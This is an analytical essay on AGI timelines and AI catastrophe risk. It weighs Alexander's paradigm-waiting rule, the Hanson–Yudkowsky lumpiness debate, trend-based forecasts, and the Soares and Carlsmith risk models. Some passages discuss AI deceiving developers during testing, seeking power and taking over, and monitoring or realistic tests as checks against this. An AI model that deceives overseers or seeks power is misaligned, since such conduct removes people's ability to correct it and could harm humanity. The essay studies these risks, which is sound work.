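|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 2 | 60% | 83% |
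| Transformer | 9 | 25% | 53% |
| Deep learning | 16 | 16% | 38% |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 59 | 5% | 14% |

If every possible share of insights found, from 0% to 100%, is equally likely, the Median Group's model gives the same formula, except that t is measured from 1945. The chance of finding the last insight within three years is then 3/84, or about 4%. Alexander gets 25% because he counts from 2017 and estimates the time to one more advance, while the Median Group estimates the time until the whole set of insights is complete.

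Someone who applied the rule throughout the 43-year gap between 1967 and 2010 would always have given a 25% chance that the next landmark would arrive within a third of the time that had passed since 1967. The landmark was that close only from 1999 onwards, about the last quarter of the gap. The rule was therefore right about the frequency, as it must be for a gap of any length, but it would not have helped anyone in 1990 work out how much of the gap was left.

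Alexander thinks the real wait will be shorter than the rule implies, because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace and AI systems will soon contribute more to the research. If AI doubled the speed of this research, three years would bring six years' worth of progress, and the 25% would become 40%. He recognises that discoveries may also get harder, but he expects the growing number of researchers to make up for this, as he thinks it usually has in other fields.

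A bigger weakness in his argument is that the rule predicts the next important paradigm, which may not be the one AGI needs. A new method for training robots could be as important as the transformer and still leave language models unable to learn on the job. If only half of such advances would supply the missing ability, the chance that the next one arrives within three years and supplies it falls from 25% to about 12%.

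A new paradigm also takes time to develop. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, but Alexander argues that companies spent most of that time building larger computers, which they now have. A shortage of data could also cause delay. The head of Odyssey, which builds world models, compares today's versions to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. World models need far more data to improve, and the best kind, first-person video of everyday tasks, is so scarce that companies pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry. If development took two of the three years, only one would be left for the discovery, and the chance of making it in time would fall from 25% to 10%.

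On the other hand, the right idea may already exist, in which case the wait would depend only on how long it takes to develop. Alexander expects companies to keep scaling language models for as long as this works, and to try existing alternatives if it stops. LeCun's designs are one candidate. OpenAI has already hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to study new designs.

The rule gives a much lower probability if AGI needs two advances. If both are as large as the transformer and researchers can pursue them independently, the chance of having both within three years is 25% × 25%, or about 6%. For three advances, it is below 2%. The chance is lower if the second advance has to build on the first, and higher if a common cause, such as AI speeding up research, makes both more likely. Alexander's conclusion is therefore strongest against people who think AGI needs only one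 more advance.

Hassabis expects AGI soon even though he thinks big ideas may be missing. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he now expects it within two to three years and defines it as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. This definition is less demanding than that of transformative AGI because it doesn't require cheap robots or wide deployment.

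Alexander's rule can test whether the two views are compatible. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nothing is missing, a 25% chance that one transformer-sized idea is missing and a 25% chance that two are. The chance of having every necessary idea within three years is then 50% + (25% × 25%) + (25% × 6%), or about 58%. The case in which nothing is missing contributes 50 of those 58 percentage points. If at least one idea is missing, the chance is about 16%.

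## Whether AI advances come in a few large pieces or many small ones

Alexander's rule estimates the wait for the next landmark in AI, but landmarks matter less if most progress happens between them. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued about this since about 2008, when they wrote for the same blog. Hanson thinks AI advances through many small improvements, as most technologies do, while Yudkowsky expects a few large advances to account for much more of the progress.

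### What lumpiness would change

On the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson explained that a team that finds a large advance might leave its rivals far behind, while small advances would leave many teams with similar systems. He also expects rapid change once AI can replace nearly all workers, but he expects it to be spread across the world. The number of main systems affects what safety research can achieve. Preventing a system's values from drifting might be enough if it is the only main one, but Hanson thinks that if there are many, it would also take strong global governance.

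Lumpiness also affects how much warning people get. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, Hanson imagined that human-level AI was 200 years away on average. If it came from a single advance that could happen at any time, there would be a 0.5% chance of it next year. If it took many small steps, it might arrive 10% earlier or later than expected, but it would be unlikely to arrive very early.

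The table divides the 200 years in this example into equal steps that happen one after another, each with an exponential waiting time. The standard deviation measures how far the arrival date typically falls from the average.

| Number of steps | Standard deviation | Chance of AI within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 years | 22% |
| 4 | 100 years | 2% |
| 10 | 63 years | 0.03% |
| 100 | 20 years | Practically zero |

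If AI advances come in many small steps, the arrival of human-level AI is easier to predict but not necessarily distant. Hanson thought in 2019 that it was at least a century away, partly because experienced researchers told him they were not close. His estimate depended on how many steps remained and how fast people were taking them, so someone could agree with him about the size of the steps and still expect human-level AI soon.

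### Hanson's evidence and AlphaGo Zero

Hanson's main evidence is research finding that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. For example, he recalled a record of the best locomotives since about 1800, in which the biggest jumps made up only a small part of the total progress. He accepted some exceptions, such as nuclear weapons. But even a large insight usually needs many smaller ones before it works well, which spreads its effects over time.

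Yudkowsky's counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used none of what people had learned about Go and still played better than earlier programs. Yudkowsky also stressed that it had improved quickly without any AI system redesigning itself.

Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how often large advances happen, just as one large earthquake shouldn't much change estimates of how often large earthquakes happen. Two such advances in a row would be stronger evidence. He later agreed that the original AlphaGo had been a lump, but said that computing had produced lumps of that size for 70 years.

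Yudkowsky complained that Hanson had not explained what, short of the world ending, would change his mind. Hanson proposed a test based on the idea that larger advances should attract more citations. If an unusually large share of progress in machine learning comes from a few large advances, a few of its papers should receive an unusually large share of its citations. Earlier research had found that citations are distributed among papers in nearly the same way in most fields, once each paper's citations are divided by the average for its field and year. Hanson expected recent machine learning papers to fit this pattern too.

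Hanson recognised that this test could fail if citations depend on a paper's rank within its field, because every field would then have the same curve however lumpy its progress was. He thought this unlikely, but suggested that data on the value of patents might be more relevant. Citations also attract further citations, so a paper can be cited much more than its contribution justifies.

One of Hanson's readers raised a different problem. Many of the improvements that led to the first nuclear bomb added nothing to its explosive yield by themselves, but together they took it from zero to 22 kilotons. When a goal is conjunctive, small advances can produce a large jump, so the size of each advance doesn't settle whether the result will be sudden.

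### AI Impacts on a jump near AGI

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, from about 2018, reviewed eleven arguments that AGI would bring a sudden jump. It defined a *discontinuity* as an advance that pushes a performance measure well above its past trend, and measured the size of the jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Computer chess, for example, had a discontinuity of just over five years in 2007. AI Impacts had confirmed only about five discontinuities of more than ten years in any technology, so it looked for reasons to think AGI would be an exception. It found none of the arguments convincing, but considered the question open.

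This count excluded measures that had been at zero, since the first unit of any new product is an infinite jump by this definition. The exclusion matters for conjunctive goals, which can stay at zero until the last requirement is met. AI Impacts replied that an important new ability would also cause a jump in some broader measure that was already above zero, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

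One of the eleven arguments is that if a machine has to match people at every part of a job before it replaces them, it will be much better than people at some parts when it does. By the time a self-driving car is safe enough for all roads, it might be far better than any human at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve suddenly. AI Impacts answered that people can use a machine's strengths before it is ready to replace them, as drivers already do with computer navigation, but admitted that this doesn't work for every skill. A computer's quick reactions, for example, are little use to a human who is still steering.

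Another argument is that a small technical improvement can cross an important threshold, as when a slightly better boat can reach the next island. AI Impacts replied with an imaginary gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel faster than 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would spend heavily to reach that speed, and the first such gun might cost nearly a hundred times as much, so value for money would not jump even though bullet speed would. This reply assumes that manufacturers know where the threshold is. AI developers can't plan their spending this way if they don't know which improvement will supply the last necessary piece.

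AI Impacts also doubted that intelligence depends on one simple algorithm whose discovery would cause a jump. Few of the many simple things people have invented caused large discontinuities. The ease of copying software did not seem to make a jump likely either, because each copy of a new program usually replaces one that is only slightly worse.

The argument that has strengthened most since 2018 is that AI will speed up its own development. AI Impacts noted that feedback loops are common but rarely become fast enough to dominate. It said that quantitative models pointing to very fast growth would strengthen the case, and forecasters have since built such models. The feedback loops in these models don't need a large insight to start, so Hanson could be right that most advances are small but wrong to expect plenty of warning.

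### Where efficiency gains came from

Researchers can measure lumpiness more directly by asking which inventions made AI training more efficient. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that better algorithms reduced the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace that gain to particular changes.

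They began with *ablations*, experiments that remove one improvement and measure how much more computation a model then needs. Most improvements in their small models gave less than a twofold gain. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing an older LSTM (long short-term memory) network with a transformer, gave a predicted total of 21.7-fold. Making all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain, because the benefits overlapped.

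They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest standard, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The transformer's advantage kept growing with scale, so they extrapolated it to the much larger models of 2023.

The other change whose benefit grew with scale was in how developers split computation between larger models and more training data. Advice from 2020, known as Kaplan scaling, gave too little weight to data. Chinchilla scaling, which replaced it in 2022, increased model size and data in equal proportion.

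These gains multiply, so the table compares them by how many times each one doubled efficiency.

| Source of progress | Gain at 2023 scale | Doublings | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold | 8.5 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7-fold | 1.9 | 16% |
| Changes whose benefit doesn't grow with scale | 2.6-fold | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360-fold | 11.7 | 100% |

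Two changes therefore account for 88% of the doublings that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. The earlier estimate of 22,000 is 6.5 times their total, and many small improvements might make up the difference. Even if small improvements made up all of it, the two large changes would still account for about 72% of all the doublings.

The 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation from experiments whose largest model had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). A small error in the estimate of how LSTMs improve with scale would greatly change the figure. The study also covers only training efficiency and ends in 2023, so it leaves out models that reason before answering, an advance that other researchers have estimated is equivalent to a tenfold increase in training computation.

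### Why the NanoGPT speedrun looks different

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. By 2025, participants had made training 15 times faster through 21 separate changes to nearly every part of the process, including the model's design, the precision of its arithmetic and the code. If all 21 had helped equally, each would have made training about 14% faster. This looks like strong evidence for Hanson's view that AI advances come in many small pieces.

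However, the contest started with a transformer, so its participants already had the largest advance in the table. They also kept the model small, which hides any improvement that helps mainly at large scale. And they competed on time, so they benefited from code that ran faster even when it did the same number of calculations, whereas Gundlach and colleagues counted only calculations.

The number of advances also depends on how someone groups them. The transformer was a single design that combined several ideas. Attention, its central mechanism, was already three years old and had improved machine translation. Other parts of the design also seem to have mattered. Counting the transformer as one advance makes progress look lumpier than counting its parts separately.

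A large advance can also produce smooth progress. The transformer's benefit grew over several years as developers used more computation. On a graph of how well language models predict text, the transformer's introduction seems to have changed the slope slightly without causing a jump. Yudkowsky could point to how much came from one design, and Hanson to how gradually the benefits appeared.

This makes trends in algorithmic progress hard to interpret. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a *mixture-of-experts* transformer, which uses only part of its network for each token. As developers train larger models, its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% each year, while it stays about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. The comparison with the LSTM therefore shows rapid progress even if nobody invents anything. Much of this progress would slow if growth in computing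 power slowed.

The same finding affects whether one developer could pull ahead. An invention that works best at large scale helps the developers with the most computing power, and may look unimpressive to anyone who can run only small experiments. A company could therefore gain a lead from an idea that its smaller rivals had already tried and dismissed.

### Whether small changes can reach a new design

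In a 2025 online debate about whether language models could become AGI, one participant argued that small improvements can't always lead from one technology to another. Evolution can change an organism gradually because the organism can still work after each small change to its DNA, and training changes a neural network's parameters in much the same way. But inventors can't turn a carriage into an aeroplane by repeatedly adjusting it, because most of the designs in between would be useless. On this view, developing technology is a *discrete search*, in which inventors have to jump between separate designs, so improving language models may never produce the design that AGI needs.

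Others replied that progress can be steady without a continuous path between designs, as long as there are many possible improvements, each fairly small, whose benefits add up. They gave the speedrun as an example. They also pointed out that researchers reached the transformer through several intermediate designs, including the LSTM.

The two sides came to recognise that they were partly discussing different things. Designs can change abruptly while performance improves smoothly, because a new kind of machine often starts out worse than the old one and people switch when it becomes slightly better. Early cars were only a little better than horses, though they worked in a completely different way. One participant who expected gradual progress gave a 50% chance that the next major AI architecture would change only the rate of improvement, without causing a jump.

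This doesn't refute the sceptic's main point, which is that if AGI needs a design nobody has tried, smooth progress in existing designs doesn't show how close AGI is. But the sceptic also needs a reason to think that the present design is the wrong one, and the history of cars and aeroplanes doesn't provide one.

### How trend-based forecasts handle missing pieces

Forecasters who extrapolate trends assume that whatever is needed for AGI will keep accumulating. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a detailed example. It uses METR's time horizons to estimate when they will be long enough for an *automated coder*, an AI that could replace all of a leading developer's programmers. It then adjusts for changes in computing power and staff, and for AI speeding up its own development. A second stage estimates when AI will match the best human researchers at *research taste*, the ability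 to choose good experiments and learn from them.

The forecast depends heavily on the shape of the trend. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) noted that one parameter in the 33-parameter model could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. METR's simpler model has eight parameters.

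The AI Futures Model contains no separate list of missing abilities. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its creators, thought in December 2025 that the most plausible gaps were continual learning and data efficiency. He was unimpressed by most claims about the limits of current AI, because developers had overcome many supposed limits in the previous decade. He also doubted that AI needed either ability to automate AI research. A developer could collect what thousands of deployed agents had learned and regularly update the model with it. He expected the missing paradigms to follow soon after AI had accelerated research.

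If Kokotajlo is right, the missing requirements may not delay AGI much, even if it is conjunctive. But his argument works only if current methods can automate research. If automating research also requires continual learning, researchers must solve continual learning before the acceleration can begin.

His colleague Eli Lifland added time for unknown problems. The model gave him a median of late 2030 for the automated coder, and he moved it to mid-2032, mainly because of possible mistakes in the model and shortages of data. He also put a 10% chance on the automated coder arriving after 2085.

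The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) gave more weight to *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Its simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to rise from 1 to 19, which is log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. These would take about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028.

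Brendan Halstead, another forecaster on the project, lowered the model's probabilities to allow for what it left out. He reduced the chance of an automated coder by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%, which is equivalent to an 11% chance that some obstacle outside the model prevents an arrival the model predicts. He also said that uplift could slow down even while the technical trend continues, if AI systems' technical skills improve faster than their judgment and trustworthiness and can't make up for shortfalls in them.

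The trends have so far held up better than the sceptics might have expected. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) noted that time horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with about 210 days historically. Developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and trained several much larger models, but had not produced a very large jump. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

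The latest surprise was also toward faster progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded from METR's November report on Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this below 4%. They now expect AI that can replace all of a company's human AI researchers in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will match or exceed top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

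Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected to the step from the first of these milestones to the second. METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, but AI might still need data from other fields that developers can't collect any faster. Progress in AI research is no evidence that they will get this data, so METR's report gives people who already believe in such a bottleneck no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli found the bottleneck plausible but had not studied it enough to take a firm position.

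### What the mathematics of 2026 can test

AI's mathematical results in 2026 partially test whether problems that seem to need new ideas can be solved by scaled-up methods. They include the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Armstrong and Sotala gave as an example of a problem that required insight. Claude, which helped to find the proof, is the kind of language model that sceptics expected to stop producing new ideas. OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated results in October, which makes it harder to dismiss the proof as a single lucky case.

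Either language models can produce the kind of insight such problems need, or the problems needed less of it than people thought. Both explanations weaken forecasts that assume only a new paradigm could supply mathematical insight.

The methods that developers scaled up already included the transformer, a very large piece, so these results don't show that AI progress comes in small pieces. They also don't show that AGI needs no further ideas. A proof can be checked step by step, so developers can train a model on proofs, and the model can try many approaches and keep the one that works. Few people can check a business strategy or a research plan as reliably. The Riemann proof also had a human co-author, so it isn't a reliable test of what Claude could have discovered alone.

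The sudden arrival of so many results is also compatible with gradual improvement. A long proof fails if any step fails, so a small gain in reliability per step can turn near-certain failure into likely success, as it can in other long tasks. Many old problems could therefore be solved in the same year without any single breakthrough that year.

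## Arguments that alignment needs many things to go right

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) treats catastrophe as conjunctive and estimates about a 5% chance of it by 2070. Nate Soares of MIRI instead treats survival as conjunctive and puts the chance of catastrophe within the lifetimes of people alive today above 90%.

### Soares's list

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) listed what humanity needs in order to survive AGI. He calls ruin disjunctive because any one of many failures could cause it, which is equivalent to calling survival conjunctive.

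| Area | What has to go right |
|---|---|
| The world | There is a way to use early AGI, at a level people can align, to stop anyone from destroying the world |
| The world | At least one leading organisation knows of such a plan and accepts it |
| The world | A leading organisation has time to build AGI, align it and use it |
| The world | No government gets in the way |
| Technical work | Alignment researchers have a central role in how developers build and deploy AGI |
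| Technical work | They foresee every lethal problem early enough to solve it |
| Technical work | They work on the problems productively |
| Technical work | Their efforts add up, or the problems need little serial work, or they have a lot of time |
| Technical work | They do much of the work before they have an AGI to study, or nobody deploys a misaligned one until they finish |
| The developer | The first teams with AGI care about alignment in the right ways |
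| The developer | Managers can tell real solutions from fake ones, even under great pressure |
| The developer | Staff can recognise signs of danger |
| The developer | The team doesn't split up and spread the technology |
| The developer | Nobody leaks the technology |
| The developer | Nobody leaks the team's main insights before it builds AGI |

Soares thinks that having enough time very likely requires either that only one organisation can build AGI for several years, or that all the organisations that can build it are cautious and avoid putting pressure on each other.

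Soares doesn't assign probabilities to the fifteen items or multiply them together. If the items were independent, an 85% chance of each would mean only a 9% chance of all of them. But he accepts that some items can make up for others. For example, a good enough technical solution might work even if the team or the world coordinated badly. People might also avoid the problem by learning to simulate human brains before they build AGI.

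Because Soares had warned Carlsmith about the multiple-stage fallacy, Soares expected readers to accuse him of making the same mistake in reverse. He granted that the requirements are correlated, because a civilisation competent enough to solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the others. Adding items to the list therefore can't lower the chance of survival below the chance that humanity is competent enough to solve every such problem. If that chance is 8%, survival is at least 8% likely whether the list has fifteen items or fifty.

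This answers the charge well, but it makes the 90% depend more on Soares's low opinion of humanity's competence than on the length of his list. His main evidence is the response to COVID-19, when the US government banned private testing and seized protective equipment that states had bought. He also thinks few AI researchers work on alignment, and most of those who do are not tackling the lethal problems. Someone who expects people to handle AI much better than they handled the pandemic could accept every item on the list and still reject the 90%.

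The list also omits a premise. The commenter titotal pointed out that Soares assumes an early misaligned AGI would defeat humanity. Soares's colleague Rob Bensinger defended the assumption by citing Go, where about a year passed between AI's first win against a professional and the last time a professional beat the best AI. Bensinger took this as a strong hint that AI would quickly surpass people in science too, but not as proof, because science depends on physical data. Another commenter objected that Soares had left out some ways to survive, such as a huge safety effort after an early accident.

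### The first critical try

Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that most of the danger comes from having only one chance, because developers have to get alignment right the first time they run an AI that could kill everyone. They can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but not from a failure that kills everyone. He thought people would solve the problem within a hundred years if they had unlimited retries.

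He also expected many alignment problems to stay hidden until AI becomes dangerous. For example, a weak AI may not be able to deceive its developers into thinking it is aligned. If deception is typical in when it first appears, about half of the problems of aligning a superintelligence will appear later.

Yudkowsky and Soares presented the argument to a wider audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares alignment with space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. Kraus (2025) reviewed the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and considered its case unproven.

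Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, developed the comparison with space probes. Engineers had designed the Viking 1 lander so that they could repair its software by radio. In 1982, an update meant to protect its battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and the lander could no longer receive updates. Yudkowsky argues that a plan to fix problems later fails if a problem damages the means of fixing it.

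Yudkowsky's second example, about testing, is the Mars Observer, which NASA lost contact with in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel vapours leaked through a valve during eleven months in zero gravity and then exploded. NASA understood the physics, had experience with earlier probes and could test equipment in vacuum chambers, but no test on Earth reproduced those eleven months. Yudkowsky argues that developers understand AI far less well than NASA understood its probe, and that they have to test alignment on systems too weak to take over. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion.

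Critics mostly accept that some failures would be irreversible, but they disagree about how much people can learn beforehand. Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, pointed out that developers might catch an AI trying to take over and learn from the attempt. He added that people sometimes succeed at difficult technical projects the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in similar situations where less is at stake. Another critic expects developers to align many general AI systems before any becomes more powerful than humanity, and thinks "last try" would be a better name than "first critical try".

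Christiano had accused Yudkowsky of confusing the claim that there is only one critical try with the claim that people can't learn much before it. Yudkowsky's 2026 essay separates the two. He accepts that earlier experiments help, as earlier probes helped NASA, but doubts that they will help enough. He also suggested calling the difficulty the "Irretrievability Problem", because he thought critics kept misunderstanding "one shot".

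This clarification didn't settle the dispute. In the discussion below the essay, Sam Marks, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, agreed that there will be critical tries but expected work with weaker AI to reduce the risk substantially. That work includes studying how weaker systems fail, using them for alignment research and strengthening the world's defences. Marks thought the essay gave no reason to expect less from this work. The examples of failed probes show that careful testing can miss a fatal problem, but examples of failure alone can't show how often this happens.

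Daniel Kokotajlo expects several critical tries, because each generation of AI will help to build the next and any generation could be misaligned. He thought humanity would have about a two-thirds chance of passing a single critical try if the only obstacle were the usual overoptimism. Two independent tries would then have a 44% chance of both succeeding, and four would have a 20% chance of all succeeding. He also expects secrecy, poor understanding of AI and especially the race between companies to make each try harder. He put the chance of failure at 80% or 90% if companies keep to their current plans, but his overall estimate is lower because governments might agree on rules that slow the race.

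Kokotajlo also described how to make a first critical try less dangerous. Very realistic tests would make it less of a first try, as long as the AI couldn't tell it was being tested. Monitoring and extra safeguards would make it less critical, because people could stop a misaligned system before it did irreversible harm. He placed much of his remaining hope in *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside an AI, which might reveal a problem in time. One reply was that a company that found a problem would carry on anyway because it feared a rival would catch up.

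### Whether more researchers would shorten the work

One item on Soares's list is that alignment researchers' efforts should add up, or "stack". If they did, a team four times as large would finish in about a quarter of the time. Soares argued in 2023 that efforts weren't stacking, because each talented newcomer started their own research programme. He named Yudkowsky, Christiano and three others as researchers whose work did little to speed up anyone else's. He thought good support might make one leading researcher about twice as fast, but his own attempts to get several leaders to work in the same direction had failed.

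Soares illustrated the problem with a deliberately crude model in which every leading researcher's approach would work, but only after 30 years of study. Recruiting more of them would not produce a solution sooner, since the first to start would still finish first. He noted that in reality some approaches take less time than others, so extra researchers help a little.

Researchers working on separate approaches could shorten the wait much more if it is hard to predict when each approach will succeed. One commenter assumed exponential waiting times, with an average of 30 years for each approach. Ten independent approaches would then produce their first success after three years on average, as fast as if all the researchers' work had added up perfectly on a single approach. If each approach instead needed at least 15 years of study and then another 15 on average, the first success among ten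 would take 16.5 years on average, and no number of researchers could bring it below 15. The argument that alignment needs serial time therefore depends on the minimum time the shortest workable approach would take, which nobody knows.

Other commenters thought researchers help each other more than Soares suggested, since even failed approaches show newcomers which directions to avoid. Academic journals also push researchers to build on earlier work, so similar incentives might help alignment researchers combine their efforts. One commenter gave examples of successful large teams, but another replied that people remember the Apollo programme and forget expensive failures such as Project Orion, an attempt to build a spacecraft powered by nuclear explosions.

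AI could also shorten the serial work by thinking faster than people. Carlsmith has argued for trying extremely hard to use AI labour to handle the alignment problem, and examined one version of this in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). But today's agents have weak research judgment. Relying on AI to do alignment research could also itself be a critical try, if people can't tell whether the AI is doing it honestly.

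### Whether alignment needs a great insight

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argued in 2022 that hard scientific problems usually require compelling insights, meaning ideas that listeners can recognise as important if true, even before they are convinced. One example is Einstein's idea that gravity is equivalent to acceleration. Ngo found none of the main ideas behind existing alignment proposals powerful enough to solve the hard version of the problem.

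Ngo thought that trial and error, which often works in machine learning, would mislead alignment researchers. In his view, the training that makes AI more intelligent also tends to make it misaligned, and without a powerful insight into how to separate the two, researchers are more likely to produce a proposal whose flaw they can't see than one that works. He also acknowledged that the problem might be easier, and that careful engineering might produce aligned AI that can solve the rest of it.

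Eric Drexler, a researcher best known for his work on nanotechnology, objected that alignment is engineering because its goal is to make something, not to understand something that already exists. Engineers reached space and turned vacuum tubes into microchips by improving and combining many components, rather than through any one compelling insight. He considered it a mistake to ask which component of an engineering solution solves the hard part of the problem.

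Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, thought great insights look clearer in hindsight. He argued that scientists often reach them through crude or mistaken ideas that they later discard, so Ngo's standard might lead people to abandon such ideas too early. Ngo welcomed this criticism and said he mainly wanted researchers to make clear whether they were claiming to have found a solution or only pursuing the best direction they had.

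Understood this way, Ngo's rule is more useful for judging a claimed solution than for choosing what to work on. It gives a reason to doubt that many small improvements will add up to a solution, but it doesn't imply that alignment is conjunctive, since one insight might be enough.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith takes the opposite approach to Soares and lists what has to happen for AI to cause a catastrophe by 2070. His argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, business strategy or persuasion, and that also make plans and understand how gaining power would help them. He gives each premise a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

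| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
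| This grows until AI permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The third and fifth premises, at 40% each, reduce the estimate most. For the third, Carlsmith expected testing to reveal many problems unless an AI hid them, and he wasn't sure how common this would be. For the fifth, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage is far from the loss of all human control. People might respond to a disaster of that size with recalls, new laws or international bans. But he also expected some developers to deploy risky systems anyway and put pressure on others to follow.

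Carlsmith warned that his numbers were unstable. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. He also thought 5% was slightly too low, and that the true figure might be a percentage point or two higher, because AI could seek power and cause a catastrophe even if some of the premises were false. But he suspected that such specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and that he was too influenced by friends who worried about AI.

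In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. Small changes to the premises' probabilities can double his earlier estimate. Raising the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% gives 10.4%. Treating the first two premises as nearly certain, which now looks reasonable, and leaving the other four unchanged gives almost 10%.

Soares thought the estimate was much too low, but the philosopher David Thorstad questioned an idea behind the argument, that AI systems with many different goals would all have reasons to seek power. Some researchers have offered mathematical theorems to support this idea, and Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to them. If he is right, the fourth premise needs other evidence, but it could still be true.

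### How the default outcome does the work

As Soares's title shows, a conjunctive account of one outcome is also a disjunctive account of its opposite, so he and Carlsmith can describe the same future in opposite ways. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* uses Carlsmith and Soares as its two examples.

The forecast depends largely on the *default outcome*, which is what a forecaster assumes will happen if any item on the list fails. Carlsmith's default is safety, and Soares's is disaster. A forecaster who knows equally little about the items on either list, and gives each of six items a 50% chance, would find disaster very unlikely under Carlsmith's default and almost certain under Soares's.

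Rob Bensinger of MIRI, in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), quotes a listener's account of Dwarkesh Patel's four-hour interview with Yudkowsky. According to the listener, Patel seemed to see human extinction as the end of a long chain of events, so that breaking any link would save humanity, while Yudkowsky saw human survival as the end of such a chain. Each therefore thought the other was making an extraordinary claim that required extraordinary evidence.

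A correct calculation gives the same answer whichever outcome is the default. Suppose developers will launch two powerful AI systems. Each has a 50% chance of being misaligned, the safeguards around each have a 60% chance of working, and these chances are all independent. A launch ends in disaster only if the system is misaligned and its safeguards fail, so each launch has a 50% × 40% = 20% chance of disaster.

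If each of two launches has a 20% chance of causing disaster, there is a 20% chance that the first causes it and a 16% chance (80% × 20%) that the first is safe and the second is not, for a total of 36%. Calculating the chance of safety first gives the same result. There is a 64% chance (80% × 80%) that both launches go well, which leaves a 36% chance of disaster.

| Calculation | Chance of disaster |
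|---|---|
| Add up both routes to disaster | 36% |
| Multiply the chances that each launch is safe | 36% |
| Mistake: count only the first launch | 20% |
| Mistake: require every system to be aligned and all safeguards to work | 91% |

Both mistakes come from filling in the list badly. Someone who assumes safety by default can forget a route to disaster, such as the second launch, while someone who assumes disaster by default can forget that one success makes up for another failure. In this example, an aligned system doesn't need working safeguards, and working safeguards can contain a misaligned system. Carlsmith and Soares each acknowledged the weakness in his own approach.

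Eli Lifland objected to Carlsmith's default in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He thought that asking how a catastrophe might happen leads people to underestimate the danger, and that they should also ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Avoiding disaster at one launch, or until 2070, isn't enough to reach that state. In the example, the chance that five launches would all be safe is only 33%.

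The calculation also depends on whether safeguards fail for the same reasons. Many AI safety researchers favour *defence in depth*, using several imperfect techniques so that disaster happens only if all of them fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether different techniques share the same weaknesses. If they do, the chance that all of them fail is much higher than the product of their separate failure rates.

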